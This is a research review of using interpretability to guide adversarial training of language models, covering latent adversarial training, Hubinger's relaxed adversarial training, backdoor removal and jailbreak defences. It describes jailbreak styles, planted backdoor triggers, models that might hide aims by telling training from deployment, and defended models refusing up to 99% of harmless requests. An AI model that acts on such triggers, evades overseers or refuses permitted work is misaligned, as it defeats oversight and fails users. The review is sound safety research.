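# Interpretability and Adversarial Training as a Feedback Loop for AI Safety

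## Background: the two methods and how they could feed each other

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Adversarial training is a method for making a network more reliable by searching for conditions under which it fails, then training it to behave correctly under those conditions. Both matter to AI safety because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so a network can pass every test they run and still have a weakness that appears only in use.

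Adversarial training can correct only the failures its search finds, and searching all possible inputs to a language model is infeasible without some idea of where to look. Interpretability can suggest where to look, but an explanation of a network's internals is hard to check until someone acts on it and the network's behaviour changes. The proposal is therefore to join the two in a loop, in which researchers find a weakness inside the model, train against it, examine the changed model, and use what they learn in the next round.

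### What interpretability describes

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for one token at one layer are that token's activation at that layer. In a mid-sized model, the activation for "bank" in "river bank" might be a list of 4,096 numbers, which would differ from the list for "bank" in "savings bank".

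Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. The formula omits a rescaling step. In the "river bank" example, attention can copy information about "river" into the stream at "bank", where later layers can use it. Because every component adds to the stream, the result is a sum, and researchers can measure each component's contribution.

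The 4,096 numbers in an activation are hard to interpret directly. Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector $\phi$ in activation space that appears to encode it. If so, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures the strength of the concept in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ should change the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, adding a direction for "French" while the model processes an English prompt should make a French answer more likely. Researchers can also test a direction by ablation, which removes the activation's component along it. For a $\phi$ of length one, the activation becomes $h - (\phi^\top h)\phi$. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as unproven, and they distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some. They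 also caution that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. For instance, a probe trained on the activations for a few thousand true and false sentences may be able to classify new sentences as true or false. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

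Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these features by representing each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For a sentence about a bridge in fog, it might replace thousands of numbers with a few dozen features, one of which responds to bridges and another to weather.

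A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together produce a behaviour. In the induction circuit, two attention heads (parallel units within the attention modules) together continue a repeated pattern. If "Anna Kowalska" has already appeared in a text, the circuit leads the model to predict "Kowalska" after the next "Anna".

Finding the circuit behind a behaviour does not yet let researchers control that behaviour. Barez and colleagues point to the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network take over when researchers disable one part, and to interventions that work on one model or task but fail on another. Any training method that relies on findings about a model's internals faces the same problems.

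### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to lower its average loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

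In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution, $\delta$ a perturbation, and $S$ the set of perturbations the adversary can use. For images, $S$ might allow a change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, too little for a person to notice. The inner part searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most while the network is fixed. The outer part then changes the network's parameters to lower the loss with that perturbation fixed. The search is repeated after each update because the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one.

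The inner step can be solved exactly for a classifier with only two inputs. Suppose the classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is right whenever the score is positive. If the adversary can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, its best choice is to move each one by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. With weights of 3 and −1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the score drops by 0.4, so any input that scored below 0.4 is now misclassified. The worst perturbation can be read directly from the weights here, but in a deep network the adversary has to search for it.

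Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for this. The procedure computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into $S$ if it falls outside, and repeats. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that such searches seldom miss a much worse perturbation, though isolated ones could still exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89%, and their best for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images.

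Language models call for a different loss. An image classifier should give the same label before and after the perturbation, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt happens to trigger it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use

$$L_{adv} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{refusal} \mid x+\delta)$$

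where $y$ is now a harmful answer and $y_{refusal}$ a refusal. The adversary perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens so as to make the harmful answer likelier and the refusal less likely, and the outer update pushes the other way. A further term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on ordinary conversations. Related methods perturb activations deeper in the network.

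### Why protection follows the search

If the loss in the inner problem is close to zero for every perturbation in $S$, none of them can fool the network on the data in question. Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee, and it is one within $S$. But the calculation leaves out perturbations outside $S$, perturbations inside $S$ that the search misses, and kinds of input that the training data lack.

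Experiments on images show that training against one type of perturbation can fail to protect a model against others, and can even make it more vulnerable to them. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against one type of perturbation at a time, then tested each classifier against 32 attacks of five types. Training against large elastic deformations, which bend an image slightly, generally raised accuracy on large deformations and lowered it on all the other attacks.

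A broader search protects better against unseen attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaced the limit on pixel changes with a limit on perceptual distance, estimated by a neural network, so that $S$ included many kinds of barely visible change. The resulting models were more than twice as accurate as the next best model against the union of five attacks, although they had not been trained on any of the five.

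For language models, Hu and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors. The first is that the search fails to find the worst perturbation near a given prompt. The second is that the training prompts cover too little of natural language, so a model that resists an elaborate optimised attack can still comply when the same request is translated or put in the past tense. Most earlier work had reduced only the first error. To reduce the second, Hu and colleagues generated varied natural prompts with a diffusion language model, a text generator that can fill in a prompt to suit a given answer, and used them for adversarial training. They tested the resulting models on 100 harmful behaviours. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, measured as the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

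| Training | Highest rate among four other attacks | Attack with generated natural prompts | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed token vectors | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed activations | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| Token vectors and optimised prompts together | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 88% | 23% | 88% |
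| Generated prompts and perturbed token vectors | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The three earlier defences look almost fully effective against the attack in the first column and nearly useless against the one in the second. Training on generated prompts without perturbation shows the opposite pattern. The combined method is the best overall, but its training prompts came from the same method as the attack in the second column. Its 32% there is therefore further evidence that training protects against the kinds of attack the search finds, but weak evidence about kinds nobody has thought of. Like the earlier methods, it also made the model less helpful. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the model's score for helpful compliance fell from 0.66 to 0.46.

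### The loop in four steps

Researchers can use interpretability to choose what to search. For example, a language model might refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. Researchers would first look for a cause by comparing activations on the two phrasings to find a direction, feature or circuit that behaves differently. Suppose a direction that tracks harmfulness responds only weakly to the past tense. To test that explanation, they would strengthen the direction on past-tense requests and check whether refusals return.

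The second step is adversarial training. The inner search now only has to weaken that one direction, on requests of every kind, and the outer update teaches the model to still refuse. If the explanation was right, the training should also help with phrasings that work for the same reason but never appeared in the training data, such as a request in an unusual language.

Third, researchers re-examine the model. Training has changed its parameters, so the old direction may no longer represent the same thing, and a probe fitted to the old model may give wrong results on the new one. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because a model that has learned to refuse anything in the past tense will do as well on the original test as one that has learned to recognise harm more reliably.

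The fourth step is to repeat the process, targeting whatever the re-examination found. Researchers who skip the re-examination are doing ordinary adversarial training with a better-informed search, which may be worthwhile, but they learn nothing about the model they have just trained.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The case for the loop contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

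One claim is that interpretability improves adversarial training. To test it, an experiment has to run the same training with and without the internal finding, using equal compute, and compare the two on attacks that neither run trained on. The only gain may be that training takes less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) starts from the finding that small circuits carry many behaviours, and reduces computation by limiting the adversarial search to the components most relevant to the bad behaviour. It also shows that protecting only the last token at the last layer was ineffective, while protecting a window of final tokens earlier in the model improved robustness substantially.

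Another claim is that adversarial training improves interpretability, meaning that it makes the network easier to explain. Testing this requires comparing a robust network with an ordinary one, using a measure of explanation that goes beyond how natural the pictures look to people. Better resistance to attack is not evidence for or against the claim.

The strongest of the three claims is that repeated rounds make a model safer. Testing it takes at least two rounds and a check for failures using a method that no round used in training. The claim could be false even if the other two were true. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in 2018 that many rounds of selection might remove exactly the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that anyone without great confidence in their tools who discovers a potentially catastrophic failure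 should treat it as a near miss and rework the project rather than train the failure away.

### Relaxed adversarial training

That warning comes from Christiano's 2018 and 2019 writing on worst-case guarantees, which also contains much of the case for the loop. He was concerned that a powerful system could perform well on average but fail disastrously on some rare input. An adversary can search for such inputs, but however long it searches, it will probably miss some that the system later encounters. Christiano therefore listed ways to make the adversary's job easier. For example, interpretability could point the adversary towards likely failures, or the adversary could directly control part of the model's internal computation. That control needs some limit, because an adversary with enough power over the internals can make any model misbehave.

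Evan Hubinger developed the idea in detail in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the objective its training rewarded. Hubinger adopted Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, a low standard that allows honest mistakes but presumably not deception.

A simple calculation shows why clean test results give limited comfort. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on $n$ independent trials in training and will face $m$ more in deployment, drawn from the same distribution. Starting from a uniform prior over its rate of acceptable behaviour, Hubinger derives a probability of at least one unacceptable act in deployment of

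$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next million trials is about one half, even after a million clean ones. That prior is pessimistic, but the estimate also assumes that deployment resembles training. This assumption is optimistic, because a model trying to hide its aims would look for differences between the two.

The worst case is a model that misbehaves only on an input nobody can build. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. A model could behave badly only when its input contains those factors. The model can check proposed factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary trying to trigger the behaviour in training would have to find the factors first, which it could not do even if it understood the model completely.

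Christiano got around this by relaxing the task so that the adversary could supply a description of an input instead of the input itself. He called such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid bad behaviour on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input with bad behaviour if one exists. The allowed descriptions therefore have to be restricted. For example, "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" cannot count, because no model could pass it.

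Hubinger found a restriction of that sort hard to state, and replaced it with a probability. Let $\alpha$ be a description, treated as a condition that an input $x$ either meets or fails, and let $C(M,x)$ mean that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. Then

$$P(C(M,x)) \approx \max_\alpha \; P(\alpha(x)) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x))$$

with every probability taken over the inputs the model will meet in deployment. The first factor is the probability that the described situation comes up. The second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. A situation with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance of bad behaviour scores 0.0009, and so outranks a situation with a chance of 1 in 5 and a 0.1% chance of bad behaviour, which scores 0.0002. Far-fetched descriptions drop out without any special rule, because their first factor is tiny. The product is the probability that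 both things happen together, so it can never exceed the true risk, and it equals the true risk when the description covers every input on which the model misbehaves.

In training, the product serves as a penalty on the model. An overseer, which Hubinger mostly pictures as a human who can consult the model itself, proposes the description and estimates both factors. Estimating the second factor requires interpretability, because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can construct and has to judge from the model's internals what it would do there. So Hubinger calls transparency the core problem, and says the tools would have to reveal, among other things, the facts the model relies on, the conditions its good behaviour depends on, and the objective of any search it runs internally.

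To raise an alarm, the overseer needs only a plausible way the model might fail, and should be suspicious of an opaque model by default. Clearing a model requires near-certainty, which is possible only if training can find a model that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to verify. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and does not prove that it can be met. Current probes and directions fall far short of it. Barez and colleagues still see a clear gap in 2026 between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

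Readers of the post also objected that penalizing whatever the overseer detects rewards a model for bad behaviour that the overseer cannot detect, and so might train the model to deceive. Hubinger replied that the check has to work only before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which the model learns to satisfy the check but not its purpose, and he expected that to be solvable. This again requires tools that can catch the problem early.

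### Bereska's 2024 proposal

Hubinger's post is about future systems and contains no experiment on a trained network. Leonard Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed studying the two fields together on existing networks. He argues for starting with small perturbations because a field that can't defend against those is unlikely to solve harder safety problems.

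Bereska collects earlier findings that link interpretability and robustness in both directions. Penalising a network for being too sensitive to small input changes made it more robust and its explanations clearer, and adversarially trained image classifiers had features that looked more natural to people. Researchers had also used interpretability tools to design attacks, and attacks to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network. The reasons for these links remained poorly understood. Bereska lists five competing theories of why adversarial examples exist, two of which concern what a network represents. In the first, attacks exploit patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive. In the second, they exploit the overlap between features in superposition. If the superposition theory is right, a network with less overlap should be both easier to interpret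 and harder to attack, which would explain why the two properties often appear together.

The proposal turns this into four experiments. The first measures superposition across architectures, checks whether it correlates with vulnerability, and tries training penalties that reduce it. The second extracts circuits from robust and ordinary networks and compares them. The third looks for brittle features or circuits, changes the training or architecture in response, and measures whether robustness improves. The fourth attacks specific circuits to test whether the explanation of a circuit predicts the attack's effect. Bereska prioritizes understanding the mechanisms over improving benchmark scores, and warns that the same knowledge could help attackers and that a convincing but wrong explanation could create false confidence. None of the four experiments trains a model, examines it and then trains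 it again, so even if they all succeeded, the claim that repeated rounds improve safety would remain untested.

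## Training against perturbations of a model's activations

The feedback loop begins by diagnosing a weakness inside the model, but latent adversarial training (LAT) skips this step. An optimiser searches for a damaging change to the model's activations, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite it, without anyone needing to know which direction, feature or circuit is at fault. LAT is therefore the baseline for the methods that follow, which first identify a mechanism and so have to protect the model better than LAT, or equally well with fewer resources.

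### Moving the adversary inside the network

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat a network as two parts. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an output. With $y_i$ as the correct output, LAT solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

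This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, except that the perturbation $\delta_i$ is applied to the activations at the chosen layer. Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation, as it does for images, and shortens it whenever its norm exceeds the bound $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this version untargeted because the adversary only has to spoil the correct output, whatever the model produces instead.

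Perturbing a language model's activations has a practical advantage over perturbing its prompt. A gradient can adjust activations by any amount, but it cannot make a small change to a prompt because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Casper and colleagues also expect many failures to require smaller changes in activation space. A network gradually converts its input into a representation based on the concepts it uses, so a failure that only a very unusual prompt would trigger may need only a modest change to that representation. They credit Christiano's and Hubinger's posts for the idea. In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary with access to the activations might produce the state that normally follows a correct pair of factors without finding the factors.

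The perturbation stands in for inputs that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues do not assume that an attacker can edit activations, and they do not aim to resist one who can.

### What the search finds in a linear model

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the rest of the model computes a safety score $w\cdot h$ from the activation $h$ and refuses whenever the score is positive. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the score is 2.6. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $h$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. For a given length, $\delta$ lowers the score most when it points directly against $w$. Because $w$ has length one, a perturbation of length 2 can lower the score by at most 2, to 0.6, so the model still refuses. A perturbation of length 3 can lower the score to −0.4, and the model then complies. Perturbations in other directions lower the score less. For example, $\delta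 = (-2, 0)$ also has length 2 but lowers the score by only 1.2.

So in a linear model the worst perturbation lies along the concept's own direction. LAT would find $w$ by itself, and knowing $w$ in advance would only save a researcher the search. Ablating $w$ is a perturbation along $w$ with a length of 2.6, and it brings the score to exactly zero.

In a nonlinear model, unlike a linear one, the worst perturbation may have to push against several signals at once. Suppose the model refuses if either of two signals is positive, so that the score is the larger of $w\cdot h$ and $u\cdot h$, with $u = (0.8, -0.6)$. The second signal starts at 1.8. A push of length 3 against $w$ drives the first signal below zero but doesn't change the second, so the model still refuses. The worst perturbation of length 2 pushes against both signals and lowers the score to about 0.84, whereas a push of the same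 length against $w$ alone leaves it at 1.8. A researcher who knew only about $w$ would train against the wrong perturbation. A gradient search can do better if it takes several steps, because the gradient points along $w$ at first and reflects the second signal only once the first has fallen to 1.8. A deep network may have many such signals, and the search can stall before it finds the best combination.

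### Choosing the size and the layers

It is hard to decide how large a perturbation to allow. A limit on length is the same in every direction, but activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a shift of a given length may be routine in one direction and unlike anything an input produces in another. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, rescaled the activation space to even out this variation before applying the limit. When they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, rescaling preserved more of its general ability but removed less of the knowledge. Casper and colleagues saw no clear difference from a similar correction. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch of data, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions, and they say they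 know of no principled way to choose the size limit.

The right perturbation size also differs between models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), using a related method in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, chose perturbations of length 15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3-8B.

Casper and colleagues perturbed a single, fairly early layer of each transformer, such as layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound on the perturbation. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's tokens, not the answer's.

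The untargeted experiments gave mixed results. Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three networks, then fine-tuned each on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. The random perturbations tested whether the adversary's search mattered. On an image classifier, LAT gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and resistance to 18 unseen attacks, and its gain on that combined measure was 68% larger than ordinary adversarial training's. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better with one training dataset and worse with another, and every method made a trojan stronger at some settings.

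### Aiming at a specified behaviour

Developers often know which behaviour they want to prevent, even if they don't know what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a target. Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmless answer $y$ (usually a refusal) and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. The adversary looks for the perturbation within the bound that minimises

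$$L_{attack} = -\log P_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1-P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The model then trains on the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ swapped and the perturbation still applied.

On its own, this objective would reward a model that refused everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a benign term, computed on ordinary conversations without perturbation. One version of this term trains the model on helpful answers. The other penalizes the model more as its predictions drift further from the original model's, and this version generally preserved the model's abilities better.

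In a direct comparison on Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against most attacks but much worse against two, although it did less damage to general performance. The table shows attack success rates for the same model with targeted LAT. The last column shows results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the token vectors and the deeper activations, so the improvement cannot be credited to LAT alone.

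| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text, first method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised text, second method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

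Training with perturbations took nine times as much computation as refusal training, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which searches for attack text throughout training. Their method performed as well or better on all but one measure and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network. They still manually found prompts that got past the defended Llama-3 model.

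### Backdoors and forgotten knowledge

Backdoors test LAT's main promise more directly, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Earlier work had found that adversarial training on prompts could leave a backdoor in place. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, so that a keyword in the prompt made a normally harmless assistant harmful. They trained without the keyword and used a general collection of harmful answers as the adversary's target. Their baseline was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

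A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after preference training alone, and +2.7 after preference training with LAT. Adding LAT worked far better than preference training alone on all five backdoors, but it may not have removed them completely. The model that scored +2.7 with the trigger scored 4.3 without it. In the weakest of the five cases, the trigger still had a considerable effect, lowering the score from 3.9 to 0.0.

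The unlearning experiments, which aimed to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, support the same conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on only two examples of the forgotten material, for up to 20 steps, and measured how much knowledge returned. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models for models trained without LAT, and 59.9% for those trained with it. One model trained with LAT had dropped from 62.5% to 26.9% on the biology questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but retraining raised its score to 55.4%. Two examples can't teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the network.

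Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that LAT removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour, and they say their results support this but do not confirm it. Behavioural scores cannot confirm it, because a model could instead keep the circuitry and learn to suppress it under more conditions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) shows that LAT changes how a model encodes refusal.

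### A wider search without a known mechanism

Work in 2026 has improved LAT without first identifying a mechanism, so methods that do identify one have a stronger baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues argue that targeting a fixed harmful answer makes the search too narrow, because the adversary keeps producing one kind of failure. Their adversary has no target answer. It learns 64 perturbations of layer 10 together and measures how each one shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over several harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the adversary maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is higher when the shifts are large and differ from one another. For example, two perpendicular shifts of length 3 give a nuclear norm of 6, while two identical shifts of that length give about 4.2.

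The difference is clearest on requests disguised as computer code. Chen and colleagues graded the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT lowered the average score from 49.9 to 6.9 against an optimised-text attack, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 against the code disguise. The new method, with its wider search, lowered the scores to 1.3 and 6.3 respectively. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were also vulnerable to the code disguise after targeted LAT, and the new method improved their scores similarly.

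Chen and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations themselves made the model less vulnerable. A model trained on the same refusals without perturbations fitted its training data fastest and remained the most vulnerable. One targeted perturbation helped somewhat, and 64 varied perturbations helped as much as 512. The variety of the search therefore seems to matter more than the number of perturbations.

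Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, went further and dropped harmful requests from the training data. They used 66 negative self-descriptions, such as "I insult people", from a public collection of personality-test items. The adversary perturbs activations to make the model agree with a statement, and the model learns to disagree anyway. On Qwen3-8B, 30 rounds of this training reduced attack success to near zero for direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Standard targeted LAT used 75 times as many examples and took 100 rounds to reduce the success of direct requests to about 5%. However, Merzouk and colleagues stopped the LAT training early, when the model's general abilities began to decline.

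Merzouk and colleagues also tested how often the models refused harmless requests that look dangerous. The original model refused 53% of them, the personality version 66%, and the model with standard LAT 99%. A defence that refuses nearly all such requests will score well on any test of harmful requests, so attack success rates for LAT mean little without a test of harmless ones as well.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that training on personality statements protects a model against jailbreaks because the statements share internal structure with harm avoidance. In their control experiments, training with the agree and disagree labels swapped, with shuffled labels, or on traits unrelated to safety could also eventually reduce attack success, but it severely damaged the model's abilities. The relevant statements give a clearly better trade-off, yet part of the protection may come from disturbing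 the model in almost any way. As a next test, Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction their training strengthens with the refusal direction, which would be the re-examination step of the loop.

### LAT against defences built on interpretability

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with a defence that uses sparse autoencoders. The researchers recorded a model's features on a harmful request alone and on the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, then selected the features that the jailbreak shifted consistently. While the model runs, the defence pushes those features back by their average shift. The defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and an operator can adjust how strongly it pushes.

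The table gives safety and then utility, both out of 100. Safety is high when answers to jailbreak prompts are harmless, and utility averages knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. In the column for limited steering, no single measure of utility may fall by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | LAT | Limited steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
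| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

On Qwen, LAT beats limited steering in both safety and utility. On Gemma-2-2B, it greatly improves safety with a moderate loss of utility. On Llama, it reduces the instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4, and Assogba and colleagues report that intermediate steering strengths reach similar safety with much less damage. The comparison is loose because LAT had about twice as much training data and because Assogba and colleagues used the same bound of 6 on all four models. If models differ in sensitivity as much as the settings of Chen and colleagues suggest, that bound may have been too large for Llama and too small for Qwen, and better tuning might change the result.

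Assogba and colleagues chose features by a statistical test and deliberately ignored their descriptions, so the success of sparse features doesn't show that anyone understood the jailbreaks. The top 25 features on Llama include some whose descriptions mention web links, musicians and healthy drinks. Steering with sparse features still worked better than steering with the raw activations, particularly on unfamiliar attacks, so the autoencoder helped even without an explanation.

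*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* offers a comparison closer to the feedback loop, because it uses knowledge of a circuit to narrow LAT's search. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, plain LAT cut the success rate of an optimised-text attack from 97% to 2%, while R2D2 left it at 58% and used 22 times as much computation per step. The circuit-guided version, which also trains far fewer parameters, used 29.6% less computation than plain LAT on average across models, but left the attack's success rate on this classifier at 15%.

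A test on a smaller model isolated the effect of narrowing the search. Dropping the least relevant quarter of the MLP neurons from the search raised attack success from 26% to 33%, and dropping half raised it to 89%. Dropping a random quarter raised it to 95%, so the analysis identified neurons that were important to the search. Here interpretability reduced the compute LAT needed but made it somewhat weaker.

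### Do internal perturbations cover real failures?

LAT helps in deployment only if bounded perturbations of the activations cover the failures that real inputs cause. The perturbations can miss some of these failures, and they can also produce activations that no real input would. Casper and colleagues point out that some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, and they regard this as an advantage because the search can reach failures for which nobody has found an input. But a model can also use capacity to resist states that never occur, which may partly explain the refusal of 99% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests.

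The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. A real prompt may move the activations further than $\varepsilon$, or in a pattern that the search never tries. Probable examples are the code disguise and, in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the attack with generated natural prompts, which training on perturbed activations hardly weakened. Chen and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than the choice of bound. Every method of this kind adds a vector to the activations, so it explores straight lines near the activations of training prompts, whereas the states that jailbreaks produce probably form a curved and more complicated set. Chen and colleagues say their own 64 directions are still only a local approximation to this set.

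These results may also not hold for larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the 2026 experiments described here used models with 1.4 to 9 billion. Merzouk and colleagues say they have not tested whether 66 statements would be enough for a larger model. A larger model might have more backup routes to the same behaviour, like the second signal in the example above, and the search would then have to find more of them.

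Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that interpretability could help shape the perturbations. Knowing how a model represents harm or refusal might help direct the search towards changes that real prompts also cause, rather than arbitrary changes of the same magnitude.

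## Finding the internal weakness to train against

In latent adversarial training, an optimiser chooses the perturbation. To direct the search themselves, researchers need to find a specific weakness inside the model and evidence that real failures depend on it. Their methods range from highlighting influential words to tracing how a jailbreak changes individual features.

### Helping people find failures

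*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) used interpretability to help human testers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the project, which Christiano had proposed. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a 304-million-parameter classifier blocked the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury to a character. The classifier failed whenever it let through a sentence that did describe one.

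Training had three rounds. Contractors wrote about 1,500 examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples into about 12,500 more, and contractors then used a tool to produce about 4,900. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change to the word's vector would change the classifier's score most. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each one lowered the score. For example, a contractor whose sentence about a broken arm scored too high might see "broken" highlighted and pick a word that kept the injury but lowered the score. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

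The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% before training and by about 41% after it. Training roughly doubled the time with or without the tool. It did no visible harm on ordinary stories, where every classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences. Most failures found in the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, so they were probably old weaknesses training had missed rather than new ones it had created.

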